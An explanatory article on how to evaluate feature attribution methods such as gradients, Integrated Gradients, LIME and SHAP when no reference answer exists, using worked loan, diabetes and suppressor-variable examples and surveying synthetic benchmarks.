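# Evaluating feature attributions without ground truth, and the use of top-k features as a substitute

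## What attribution values and top-k feature sets are

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a machine learning model's individual predictions. A model computes an output from a list of inputs, called features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a document or the columns of a spreadsheet. An attribution method gives each feature a number for how much it mattered to that output. Developers use these numbers to find faults in their models, and a doctor can use them to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis.

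Dozens of attribution methods exist, and two of them applied to the same prediction often give different values. For most real models, nobody knows the correct values, so evaluators have mostly used a substitute test. They take the k features with the highest values, remove either these features or all the others from the input, and measure how the output changes.

### One loan decision

Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a small model of four features: yearly income in thousands, debt payments as a percentage of income, years in the current job, and missed payments on record. The output to explain is the score, s(x), where x stands for one applicant's four values. Here the score is the log-odds of approval, meaning the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal. Zero means even chances, and a negative score makes refusal the likelier outcome. The model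 is

s(x) = −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt share + 0.1 × years in job − 0.8 × missed payments

An applicant earns 60 thousand, spends 20% of it on debt, has held her job for 3 years and has missed 2 payments. Her score is −0.1, which is a little under an even chance. The bank refuses her, and she asks why.

One reasonable reply is to compare her with the average applicant, who earns 50 thousand, spends 30% on debt, has 6 years in the job, has missed 0.5 payments, and scores 0.5. Her extra missed payments lower her score by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points. Her income raises it by 0.5, her low debt raises it by 0.4, and her short time in the job lowers it by 0.3. The list (0.5, 0.4, −0.3, −1.2) is an attribution vector, with one signed number per feature.

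The average applicant serves here as the baseline, the set of values that replace "removed" features. Replacements are needed because most models cannot run with arbitrary inputs missing, as Lundberg and Lee point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause.

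A top-k set consists of the k features with the highest attribution values. With k = 2 and signed values, the applicant's set is income and debt share, which both counted in her favour and so don't explain why the bank refused her. With absolute values, the set is missed payments and income. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ranks features by absolute value. The set also depends on which score is being explained. Researchers often explain the score of the class the model predicted, as *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does, because a model in use has no true label. If the bank explained the log-odds of refusal, every sign would flip and the signed top-2 set would become missed payments and years in job.

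### How the main methods get their numbers

The simplest attribution methods use gradients. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the loan model, it is the feature's coefficient. Gradients can miss a feature that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1.

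Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. Analysts of linear models look at each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value, and gradient times input extends this practice to neural networks.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets round the flat spot by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

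attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses 64 steps and a baseline of zero.

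*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no gradients. LIME makes many copies of the input, alters random parts of each, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attributions. The user limits how many coefficients can be nonzero, so a LIME explanation is often already a short list of features.

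SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Every feature starts at its baseline, and the features switch to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature switches, taken over all possible orders. The order matters when features act together. If the score is the product of two features that each go from 0 to 1, the whole increase comes when the second one switches, so averaging over both orders gives each feature one half. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and handles features that haven't yet switched by averaging over the values they might take. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of the features, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Most software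 therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

For a linear model with independent features, SHAP reduces to the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the calculation the bank made above. The methods then give the refused applicant three different lists:

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × input, or Integrated Gradients from zero | SHAP, or Integrated Gradients from the average applicant |
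|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Debt share | −0.04 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Years in job | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Sum | −0.69 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The three methods disagree even though the arithmetic is correct and the model is fully visible. Gradient times input measures debt from zero, so any debt counts against the applicant, while SHAP measures it from the average, so her modest debt counts in her favor. The gradients also depend on the units, so giving income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would make its gradient a thousand times smaller. Ranked by absolute value, the top-2 features are missed payments and years in job for gradients, and income and missed payments for both gradient times input and SHAP. But income's value is 3.0 in one of those last two lists and 0.5 in the other, and two of the four features have opposite signs.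 Someone who saw only the top-2 sets would think those two explanations were the same.

SHAP's attributions sum to −0.6, the applicant's score of −0.1 minus the average applicant's score of 0.5. Gradient times input's attributions sum to 0.9, her score minus the score of −1 for an application full of zeros. Attributions that sum to s(x) − s(x′) in this way satisfy additive completeness. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have this property by construction, while gradient times input is guaranteed to have it only when the model is linear. The gradients sum to −0.69, but this total has no meaning because it adds points per thousand of income to points per missed payment.

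*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". With completeness, a value of −1.2 represents 1.2 points subtracted from the score, rather than just an attribution larger in magnitude than −0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is most desirable when people use the score as a quantity, for instance to set an insurance premium, and not only to pick the most likely class. But it is a weak check because it fixes only the total, so a vector that assigned the entire −0.6 to years in job would pass.

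### Four explanations of one diabetes prediction

The differences are harder to explain for a neural network, because nobody can read off its coefficients. Rawal and colleagues ran four attribution methods on a neural network's prediction that one patient in the Pima Indians data, a standard medical dataset, was diabetic. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reprints the four results.

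Gradients ranked the diabetes pedigree function, which summarises family history, as the top feature. SHAP ranked glucose first and gave body mass index (BMI) a negative value, as evidence against diabetes. LIME and Integrated Gradients both gave glucose and BMI positive values, but LIME gave insulin a negative value, while the important negative feature for Integrated Gradients was blood pressure. A doctor checking whether this patient's BMI pushed the model towards "diabetic" would therefore conclude that it did from LIME or Integrated Gradients, but that it didn't from SHAP.

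Different baselines could cause this, as the loan table suggests. A patient whose BMI is above zero but below average could get a positive value from one baseline and a negative value from another, even though the model treats BMI the same way in both cases. Rawal and colleagues point to another possible cause. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial inputs, and the model may behave erratically on those that are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. In either case, ranking by absolute value would hide the conflict over BMI, because a large positive value and a large negative one both put the feature in the top-k set.

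Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues that found similar disagreement among six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the features are in the same order and 0 means the orderings are unrelated.

### Why nobody can simply mark the answers

In the diabetes case, the explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients look more plausible than the one from SHAP, because a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect, whereas faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model does. Medical knowledge can't settle which explanation is most faithful, because a model can do things that no doctor would expect. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image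 Domain* that an explanation can make sense to people without being true to the model's workings.

An explanation can seem implausible and still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on messages it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. A reader who judged explanations by whether they made sense would have rejected it. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier could easily have learned it as a shortcut.

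Researchers still commonly judge explanations by eye. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. One in three of those papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, and only one in seven ran a user study.

Classifiers are easier to evaluate than feature attributions. People label a collection of examples, set part of it aside, and count how often the model's predictions match the labels on that part. ImageNet for image recognition and MMLU for language understanding are well-known collections of this kind. The bank can test its model in much the same way, since in a few years it will know which of its borrowers repaid. But it can't learn from any later event whether missed payments contributed −1.2 points or −1.6 to one refusal.

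Labels for a model's predictions also can't show whether an explanation of those predictions is correct. Suppose a second bank's model agrees with the first bank's on every applicant in the test file, but relies on the postcode, because missed payments cluster in certain districts. Both models score the same against the repayment records. Researchers call a group of models with such similar predictions a Rashomon set, and Rawal and colleagues want explanations in order to tell the models in it apart.

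Suppose an attribution method ranks the postcode first. The model may rely on postcodes, which the bank would urgently want to know, or it may ignore them and the method is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues found it so hard to separate model errors from attribution errors by experiment that they instead listed mathematical properties a good method should have. Gevaert and colleagues say that there are no "perfect" attribution scores to compare with.

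This leaves two questions. The first is why there is no reference answer. The correct attribution values may exist but be hard to obtain, or "how much a feature mattered" may have no single meaning until someone chooses a baseline and a rule for dividing the credit. The second is what an evaluator can learn from a top-k score instead, especially how much a good score for a set of k features shows about the signs and sizes of the attribution values used to select them.

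## Deciding what a correct attribution would be

An attribution can lack a reference answer even when the model is fully known. A model with two features is enough to show this. Let the score be

s(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

and take the input x = (1, 5), which scores 8. The gradient is (3, 1). From a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 3 × 1 = 3 points and x₂ contributes 1 × 5 = 5 points, which gives (3, 5). From the baseline (0, 4), which scores 4, x₁ still contributes 3 points, but x₂ has moved by only 1 and contributes 1 point, which gives (3, 1).

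All three calculations are correct, but x₁ is the top feature in two of the lists and x₂ in the other. The two lists with the values (3, 1) match by coincidence, because the gradient's 1 is a rate, in points per unit of x₂, while the contribution's 1 is a number of points.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give these same contributions when the model is linear, so a more sophisticated method wouldn't help. The lists differ because the gradient measures how fast the score changes with each feature, while the contributions measure how much each feature accounts for the gap between this score and the score of another input, which the analyst has to choose.

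Researchers can still disagree about the correct attribution after choosing the average input as the baseline. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, both features equal 2, and each feature can only be 1 or 2. If x₁ equals 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ in 10%, their averages are 1.9 and 1.1, so their contributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi had objected to such results because the model treats the two features identically and they have the same value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, see no problem, since the value farther from its average does more to make the output unusual. Both views are reasonable, and the formula x₁ + x₂ gives no reason to prefer either.

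Sarpong and Commey use an interaction between two features as an example of what they call "disagreement without error". The score is x₁ times x₂, and both features equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. In their view, it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, and the useful question is which assumptions the user wants.

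### A feature the model needs but the target doesn't depend on

Evaluators could agree on a baseline by convention, but they would still have to decide whether an attribution should describe the model or the data behind it. They cannot avoid this choice when the model uses a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the target (the quantity the model predicts) but still improves the predictions.

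Imagine that one microphone picks up a voice and the hum of a fan, while a second picks up only the hum. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the voice. In the same way, let the target be a signal that is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and let

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, s(x) = x₁ − x₂ = signal

If the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, guessing the signal from the sign of x₁ alone is right about 69% of the time. Guessing from x₂ alone is no better than chance, but the model, which uses both features, is always right.

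For an input with signal 1 and noise −3, x₁ is −2, x₂ is −3 and the score is 1. Relative to a baseline of zero, which is also each feature's average, x₁ contributes −2 and x₂ contributes +3. The top feature by signed or absolute value is x₂, although it contains no information about the signal.

Suppressors can easily arise in medicine. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, in a population where the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

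Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. If the reading is 125, diabetes would explain the extra 40 points in a patient who ate nothing, but breakfast would explain them in one who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. Given the reading, a high carbohydrate intake therefore makes diabetes less likely, and its Shapley value is negative. The calculation is correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

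### The case for requiring an association with the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an attribution method should give importance only to features that have a statistical association with the target. They call this the statistical association property. In symbols, where eⱼ is the importance of feature xⱼ and y is the target,

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

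This condition is necessary but not sufficient for an attribution to be correct. In the microphone example, it requires the attribution for x₂ to be zero but does not determine the attribution for x₁.

Their main argument is that people already assume such an association when they use attributions. A radiologist who sees high importance on tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss the model, even if it used that tissue only to correct the rest of the image. An auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on sex can't tell whether the model exploits sex or removes its effect from other features. *Feature salience* (2026) applies the same reasoning to watermarks in images. Attributions alone don't show whether a model uses a watermark as a shortcut or only to cancel out unwanted variation. In the second case, "correcting" the model could lower its accuracy for no benefit.

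Most popular methods fail the condition. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the output of a range of methods in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They used a slightly more general version of the example, in which the noise in x₁ and x₂ is correlated but not necessarily identical. The best possible classifier is linear and gives x₂ a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore all attribute importance to x₂. So do partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature, and counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision.

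Tests that remove or scramble features also make the suppressor look important. Removing x₂ from the model x₁ − x₂ leaves the noise in x₁, so the predictions get worse. An evaluator using such a test would count a high attribution for x₂ as a success. Haufe and colleagues conclude that attribution methods and the usual metrics for judging them have the same limitations.

Keeping only the top features doesn't solve the problem either, because the suppressor can rank first. Suppose the second microphone records the hum at a third of the strength that the first does. The model then has to compute x₁ − 3x₂ to cancel the hum, so the gradient is (1, −3). Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also describe cases where the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature.

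A few methods give the suppressor zero attribution. The simplest is Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, the output equals the signal, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so Pattern gives (1, 0). Another method, FIRM (feature importance ranking measure), takes the average output at each value of a feature and measures how much that average varies. For x₂ the average is 0 at every value, so FIRM also gives it zero.

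In experiments, these methods did much better than the popular ones. Wilming, Budding and colleagues trained linear classifiers on synthetic 64-pixel images in which they knew which pixels were associated with the class. They scored each method by how well it ranked those pixels above the others, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. When the classifiers were nearly perfect, Pattern and FIRM came close to 1, SHAP did moderately well, and LIME and two permutation methods stayed near 0.6. The permutation methods gave less importance to a corner that contained only signal than to one that contained only a distractor.

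These scores depend on accepting the association requirement, which can exclude relevant features when it is applied to one feature at a time. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal chance, and the target is their product. The two features together determine the target, but neither would receive credit under the requirement because each alone gives no information about it.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) encounter this case in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, which extends Pattern to nonlinear models by applying it to a linear approximation around each input. In one test, the class depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Features x₁ and x₂ each contain one of the signals plus or minus some noise, and x₃ contains only the noise. Their method correctly assigns x₃ almost no importance, whereas LIME, SHAP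 and gradients do assign it importance. But x₁ and x₂ have no individual association with the class either, and Gjølbye and colleagues still treat them as important. They therefore apply a looser condition in practice than the written one.

Martin and Haufe also accept that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. They propose a version of the Shapley value that measures a feature's association with the target while treating the other features as if someone had set them by hand. If someone set a glucose reading by hand, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so the carbohydrates get an attribution of zero. This method requires knowing what causes what in the data, which generally can't be learned from observations alone.

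### The reply that an attribution describes the model

Janzing and colleagues instead treat the model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish the real properties of a person or object from the numbers someone enters into the system. In their account, an attribution concerns only the entered numbers, so the causes of diabetes are irrelevant to it.

This distinction explains much of the dispute over suppressors. Haufe and colleagues say, of an example almost identical to x₁ − x₂, that interventions on x₂ would not affect the model's output. That is true if the intervention changes the world, because when the fan gets louder, both microphones pick up more hum and the difference stays the same. But if the intervention changes only the model's input, the claim is false, since raising x₂ alone by 1 lowers the score by 1.

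The effect of changing one input can matter in practice. If the second microphone breaks and records only silence, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to about 69%. An attribution of zero for x₂ would therefore mislead an engineer deciding which microphone to protect, but it would be correct for someone studying what distinguishes the two signals.

Janzing and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error. The model's score is x₁, so it doesn't use x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁ throughout the data. Both features are 0 or 1 equally often. Whether a Shapley value credits x₂ depends on how the calculation fills in missing features. Marginal averaging, which Janzing and colleagues recommend, draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that match the known features, so if x₂ is known to be 1, x₁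 must also be 1. When both features equal 1, marginal averaging gives x₁ a credit of 1/2 and x₂ a credit of 0, while conditional averaging gives each 1/4.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averaging but used marginal averaging as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averaging is the right definition, and that attempts to "improve" it by estimating the conditional version are a mistake.

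Pattern, which handled the suppressor well, credits the unused copy, because x₂ rises and falls with the output as much as x₁ does. A related method, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by its Pattern value when the model is linear. It gives x₂ zero in both examples, because the suppressor has zero covariance with the output and the unused copy has zero weight. The table compares the two examples, assuming that the target in the second is x₁.

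| | Score x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is the noise | Score x₁, where x₂ is a copy of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the input x₂ changes the score | Yes | No |
| x₂ has an association with the target | No | Yes |
| Shapley value with marginal averaging credits x₂ | Yes | No |
| Shapley value with conditional averaging credits x₂ | Yes | Yes |
| Pattern credits x₂ | No | Yes |
| PatternAttribution credits x₂ | No | No |

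Marginal averaging agrees with the first row of the table and Pattern with the second. No method could agree with both rows, because they contradict each other. PatternAttribution gives no credit to a feature that fails either test, but an engineer using it would still not learn that the model relies on the second microphone.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the one with the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the Shapley values came from marginal averaging. In a second experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of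 them. Conditional averaging found more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of similar ones.

The loan result was close to guaranteed because, for a linear model, marginal averaging gives each feature a value equal to the amount the score changes when that feature is set back to its average. The experiment therefore shows that marginal averaging suits people who want to change the model's output, but it can't show that they should want to. An applicant who changes an input to get a loan may be no more likely to repay it.

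Conditional averaging can also help check for hidden bias. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without giving it body mass index (BMI), conditional averaging still credited BMI because other features were correlated with it. The same calculation could reveal that a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature its developers removed.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and they say that no single explanation can meet every need. Their strongest point is that the same weights can have different roles. A model with weights 1 and −1 may be cancelling noise or combining two independent pieces of evidence, and we can tell which only from the data. An attribution that describes the model correctly can therefore still mislead someone who wants to know why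 the model works. Credit given to a suppressor should be called a "false positive" only if the attribution was supposed to describe the target.

### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Researchers who say that attributions have no ground truth can mean that there is no agreed definition of a correct attribution, that nobody can compute the value a definition specifies, or that there is no record of the model's reasons. These problems have different solutions.

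The examples so far all lack an agreed definition of a correct attribution. Deciding what the explanation is for helps settle one. More computing or more access to the model wouldn't help, because the sums are already exact and the model's whole formula is on the page. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) criticises researchers for setting up benchmarks without this step, and suggests defining a benchmark by how well an explanation serves its purpose, which restores "some notion of ground-truth". For s = 3x₁ + x₂, someone who asks for contributions relative to (0, 4) has a single correct answer, (3, 1), and can mark any other answer as wrong. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so the decision can't satisfy everyone.

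Even after a definition is chosen, the value it specifies may take too long to compute. Computing an exact Shapley value generally requires evaluating all 2ᵈ subsets of d features. The loan model has only 16 subsets, but a 64-pixel image has about 18 billion billion, which would take more than 580,000 years at a million subsets per second.

More computing reduces this problem. When software estimates the values from a random sample, quadrupling the sample halves the typical error. Access to the model's structure can help even more. For a linear model, the formula the bank used is enough, and for models built from decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact values without going through every subset.

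Neither remedy is enough for conditional averaging, which also requires knowing, for every subset of features, how the missing features are distributed given the known ones. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that a real dataset would need enough examples of exponentially many combinations of features. Fifteen yes-or-no features have 32,768 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people has no examples of more than two-thirds of the combinations. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, so researchers have to collect more data, assume a shape for the distribution, as Chen and colleagues do, or create synthetic data with a known distribution, as Liu and colleagues do.

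A neural network that refuses a loan leaves no record of its reasons, whereas a person can write theirs down, although the note may be inaccurate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, say that, strictly speaking, nobody can annotate the correct explanation of a network's output. Some researchers had tried to avoid this problem by adding an irrelevant object to an image and expecting its pixels to get zero attribution. Zhang and colleagues object that this assumes the network didn't learn to use the object.

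Their own solution shows how easy it is to confuse the three problems. They treat the Shapley value as the ground truth, with average pixel values as the baseline, and estimate it by sampling to reduce the computation needed. But by choosing the Shapley value and this baseline, they also defined what counts as correct, so a low error on their metric shows only that an attribution is close to the one they chose.

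Full access to a network provides a complete record of its computation, including every weight and intermediate result. An investigator can rerun the model on any input and refute some claims outright, for example by proving that a credited feature never affects the score. But the record doesn't determine how to divide credit among the features that do affect the score. For s = 3x₁ + x₂, the complete record is two coefficients, two inputs and a sum, and it is equally consistent with the attributions (3, 1) and (3, 5).

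## Finding or building a reference answer

Given a baseline, we can work out the correct contributions for s = 3x₁ + x₂ by hand, but not for a network with millions of weights. Researchers who want to check whether attributions are correct therefore use models simple enough to read, or build the data or the model themselves so that they know in advance which features matter.

### Reading the answer off a linear model

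The coefficients of a linear model are the easiest reference to obtain. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods with the coefficients of logistic regression models, which are linear in the log-odds like the bank's loan model. One of these models used 23 financial features to predict whether homeowners would repay a line of credit. Gradients and Integrated Gradients ranked the features exactly as the coefficients did, giving a rank correlation of 1, and LIME reached 0.95. SHAP and gradient times input reached only 0.29. These two also scored about 0.20 on a measure of overlap between top-k sets, not much better than the 0.15 for random numbers.

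SHAP values are easiest to compute for this kind of model, and their low score here is mostly due to the choice of reference. In the loan example, the coefficients and the SHAP values are both exact, but an evaluator who used the coefficients as the reference would mark SHAP's signs for debt share and years in job as wrong.

Coefficients are also the same for every input, so a ranking based on them can't explain why the bank refused one applicant and accepted another. It puts years in the job second even for an applicant with exactly the average 6 years, whose score would stay the same if the bank replaced her value with the average.

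Integrated Gradients did well only because Agarwal and colleagues switched off its last step, which multiplies the average gradient by the feature's distance from its baseline. The average gradient alone is proportional to the coefficients. The full method with a baseline of zero would have ranked the features in the same order as gradient times input, and scored just as low. The comparison can confirm that software computes gradients correctly, but it can't show that gradients explain a prediction better than SHAP does. A fair test of SHAP would need a separate reference for each input, calculated by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average.

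### Computing Shapley values on synthetic data

Liu and colleagues built XAI-Bench, a collection of synthetic datasets, so that they could compute Shapley values with conditional averaging. In the simplest datasets, every feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Given only that x₂ is 1, the average value of x₁ is ρ.

Suppose the score is x₁, both features equal 1, and ρ is 0.5. The average score is 0 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when x₁ is known. So x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, which averages to 0.75, and x₂ gets the remaining 0.25. The calculation is the same for a neural network, except that the evaluator must average the network's outputs over many samples.

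Liu and colleagues trained a network on data with ρ = 0.5 and measured how closely each method's attributions correlated with these reference values. SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent features, reached 0.93, ahead of SHAP at 0.81 and LIME at 0.71. The order was the same on a simulated wine dataset. To build it, they copied the correlations among 11 measured properties of real wines and labeled the simulated wines using a model of the real ratings.

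These scores show how well each method estimates one kind of Shapley value. SHAP scored lower because it treats the features as independent. Janzing and colleagues consider that the right choice, so they wouldn't count the gap as an error. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so attributions of 7.5 and 2.5 would correlate perfectly with the reference values of 0.75 and 0.25.

### A reference for the data can be wrong for the model

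Liu and colleagues computed their Shapley values from the trained model's outputs, so the values describe that model. Many other benchmarks take their reference from the rule that generated the labels, and a model may learn a different rule. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset with features A, B, C and D whose labels depend only on A and B. If A is correlated with C, and B with D, a model can use C and D instead and still be very accurate. The benchmark then gives a bad mark to an attribution that correctly credits C and D, and a perfect mark to one that wrongly credits A and B.

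Agarwal and colleagues address this problem by generating data in which the features are independent, so that C and D carry no information about A and B. Their generator places points in well-separated clusters and draws the features independently within each cluster. For each cluster, it randomly picks which features will affect the labels and how strongly. They then prove that the most accurate model possible must rely on the features that generated the labels. They argue that if a model relied on other features, a model that used the right ones could be more accurate.

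This proof covers only the most accurate model, although Agarwal and colleagues extend the conclusion to "any accurate model". Their own logistic regression model was right on 82% of the synthetic test points, but it can't follow a different rule in each cluster because it has a single list of coefficients. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *XAI-Units* that the imperfect models produced by training aren't guaranteed to match the reference.

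Even a perfect model must identify a point's cluster before it can apply the right rule, and to do this it may need a feature that the reference counts as irrelevant. Small changes to that feature within the cluster wouldn't affect the score, but replacing it with a distant baseline value could.

Independent features also make the test easier than most real problems, because they rule out suppressors and unused copies, the two cases in which the choice of definition matters most. A method could do well on independent features and still mislead people about hospital data, where almost everything is correlated.

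### Planting a feature that the model has to use

Instead of removing correlations, researchers can add a feature to real data, but they also have to make sure that the model depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal, and argued that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) trained a model on these pictures and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone.

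Zhou and colleagues prevent this by first making the original features less useful. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so such a model can only guess. They then alter each input according to its new label, for example by watermarking only the positive images. A model that exceeds the accuracy limit must be using the watermark.

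A model could also beat the limit by luck on a small test set, but with 200 test images and random labels, the chance of getting 95% right by guessing is far below one in a trillion.

The reference has to include every place where an alteration could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model may look only at the top and treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class. An evaluator who expected attributions for negative images only at the bottom would reject a correct explanation that highlights the top.

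#### Results for images

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar birds, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, using completely randomised labels. Each network's images had one of five alterations: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark. About 70 of the networks passed 95% accuracy. For these networks, the researchers measured the share of total absolute attribution that fell inside the altered region, which they expected to be close to 100%.

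None of the five methods they tested consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This makes sense for LIME, which covers parts of the image and so can hide a watermark but can't create one.

The target of 100% may be too strict, because features that don't affect the model's accuracy can still affect its score. Suppose the watermark raises the log-odds from −5 to 5, and the bird's appearance shifts them by up to 2 in either direction. The network would never make a mistake, but a correct attribution would still give the bird some credit.

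Other results don't depend on this target. As its accuracy rose during training, a network must have relied more and more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should have risen too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and alteration. SHAP also gave watermarks a smaller share when their text was smaller, although developers most need help with artefacts they can't easily see.

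Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1, so that the birds became informative to varying degrees. They used a Shapley value with accuracy as the payoff and two players, the altered region and the rest of the image. At r = 0.8, the region raises a perfect classifier's accuracy by 0.5 if it is added first and by at least 0.2 if it is added second. The average of 0.35 is 70% of the total gain of 0.5, and in general the region's share must be at least 1.5 − r. SHAP's attributions fell as r rose for watermarks, as expected, but not for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence of error, because the bound applies to credit for accuracy, while the methods divide credit for a score.

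#### Results for text

For text, Zhou and colleagues used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, and networks trained on these reviews were more than 97% accurate. They first tested attention, the weights that some networks use to combine information from different words, which people often read as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs.

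They then made the task harder by adding decoys. In one half of each review the articles depended on the label, and in the other half the researchers chose them at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the decoys received 12.6%. When they were in the first half, they received 15.9% on average and the decoys 5.9%, but the share for the informative articles varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. A likely reason is that these networks mix each word with its neighbours before they compute attention, so the weight on one word can reflect information from another.

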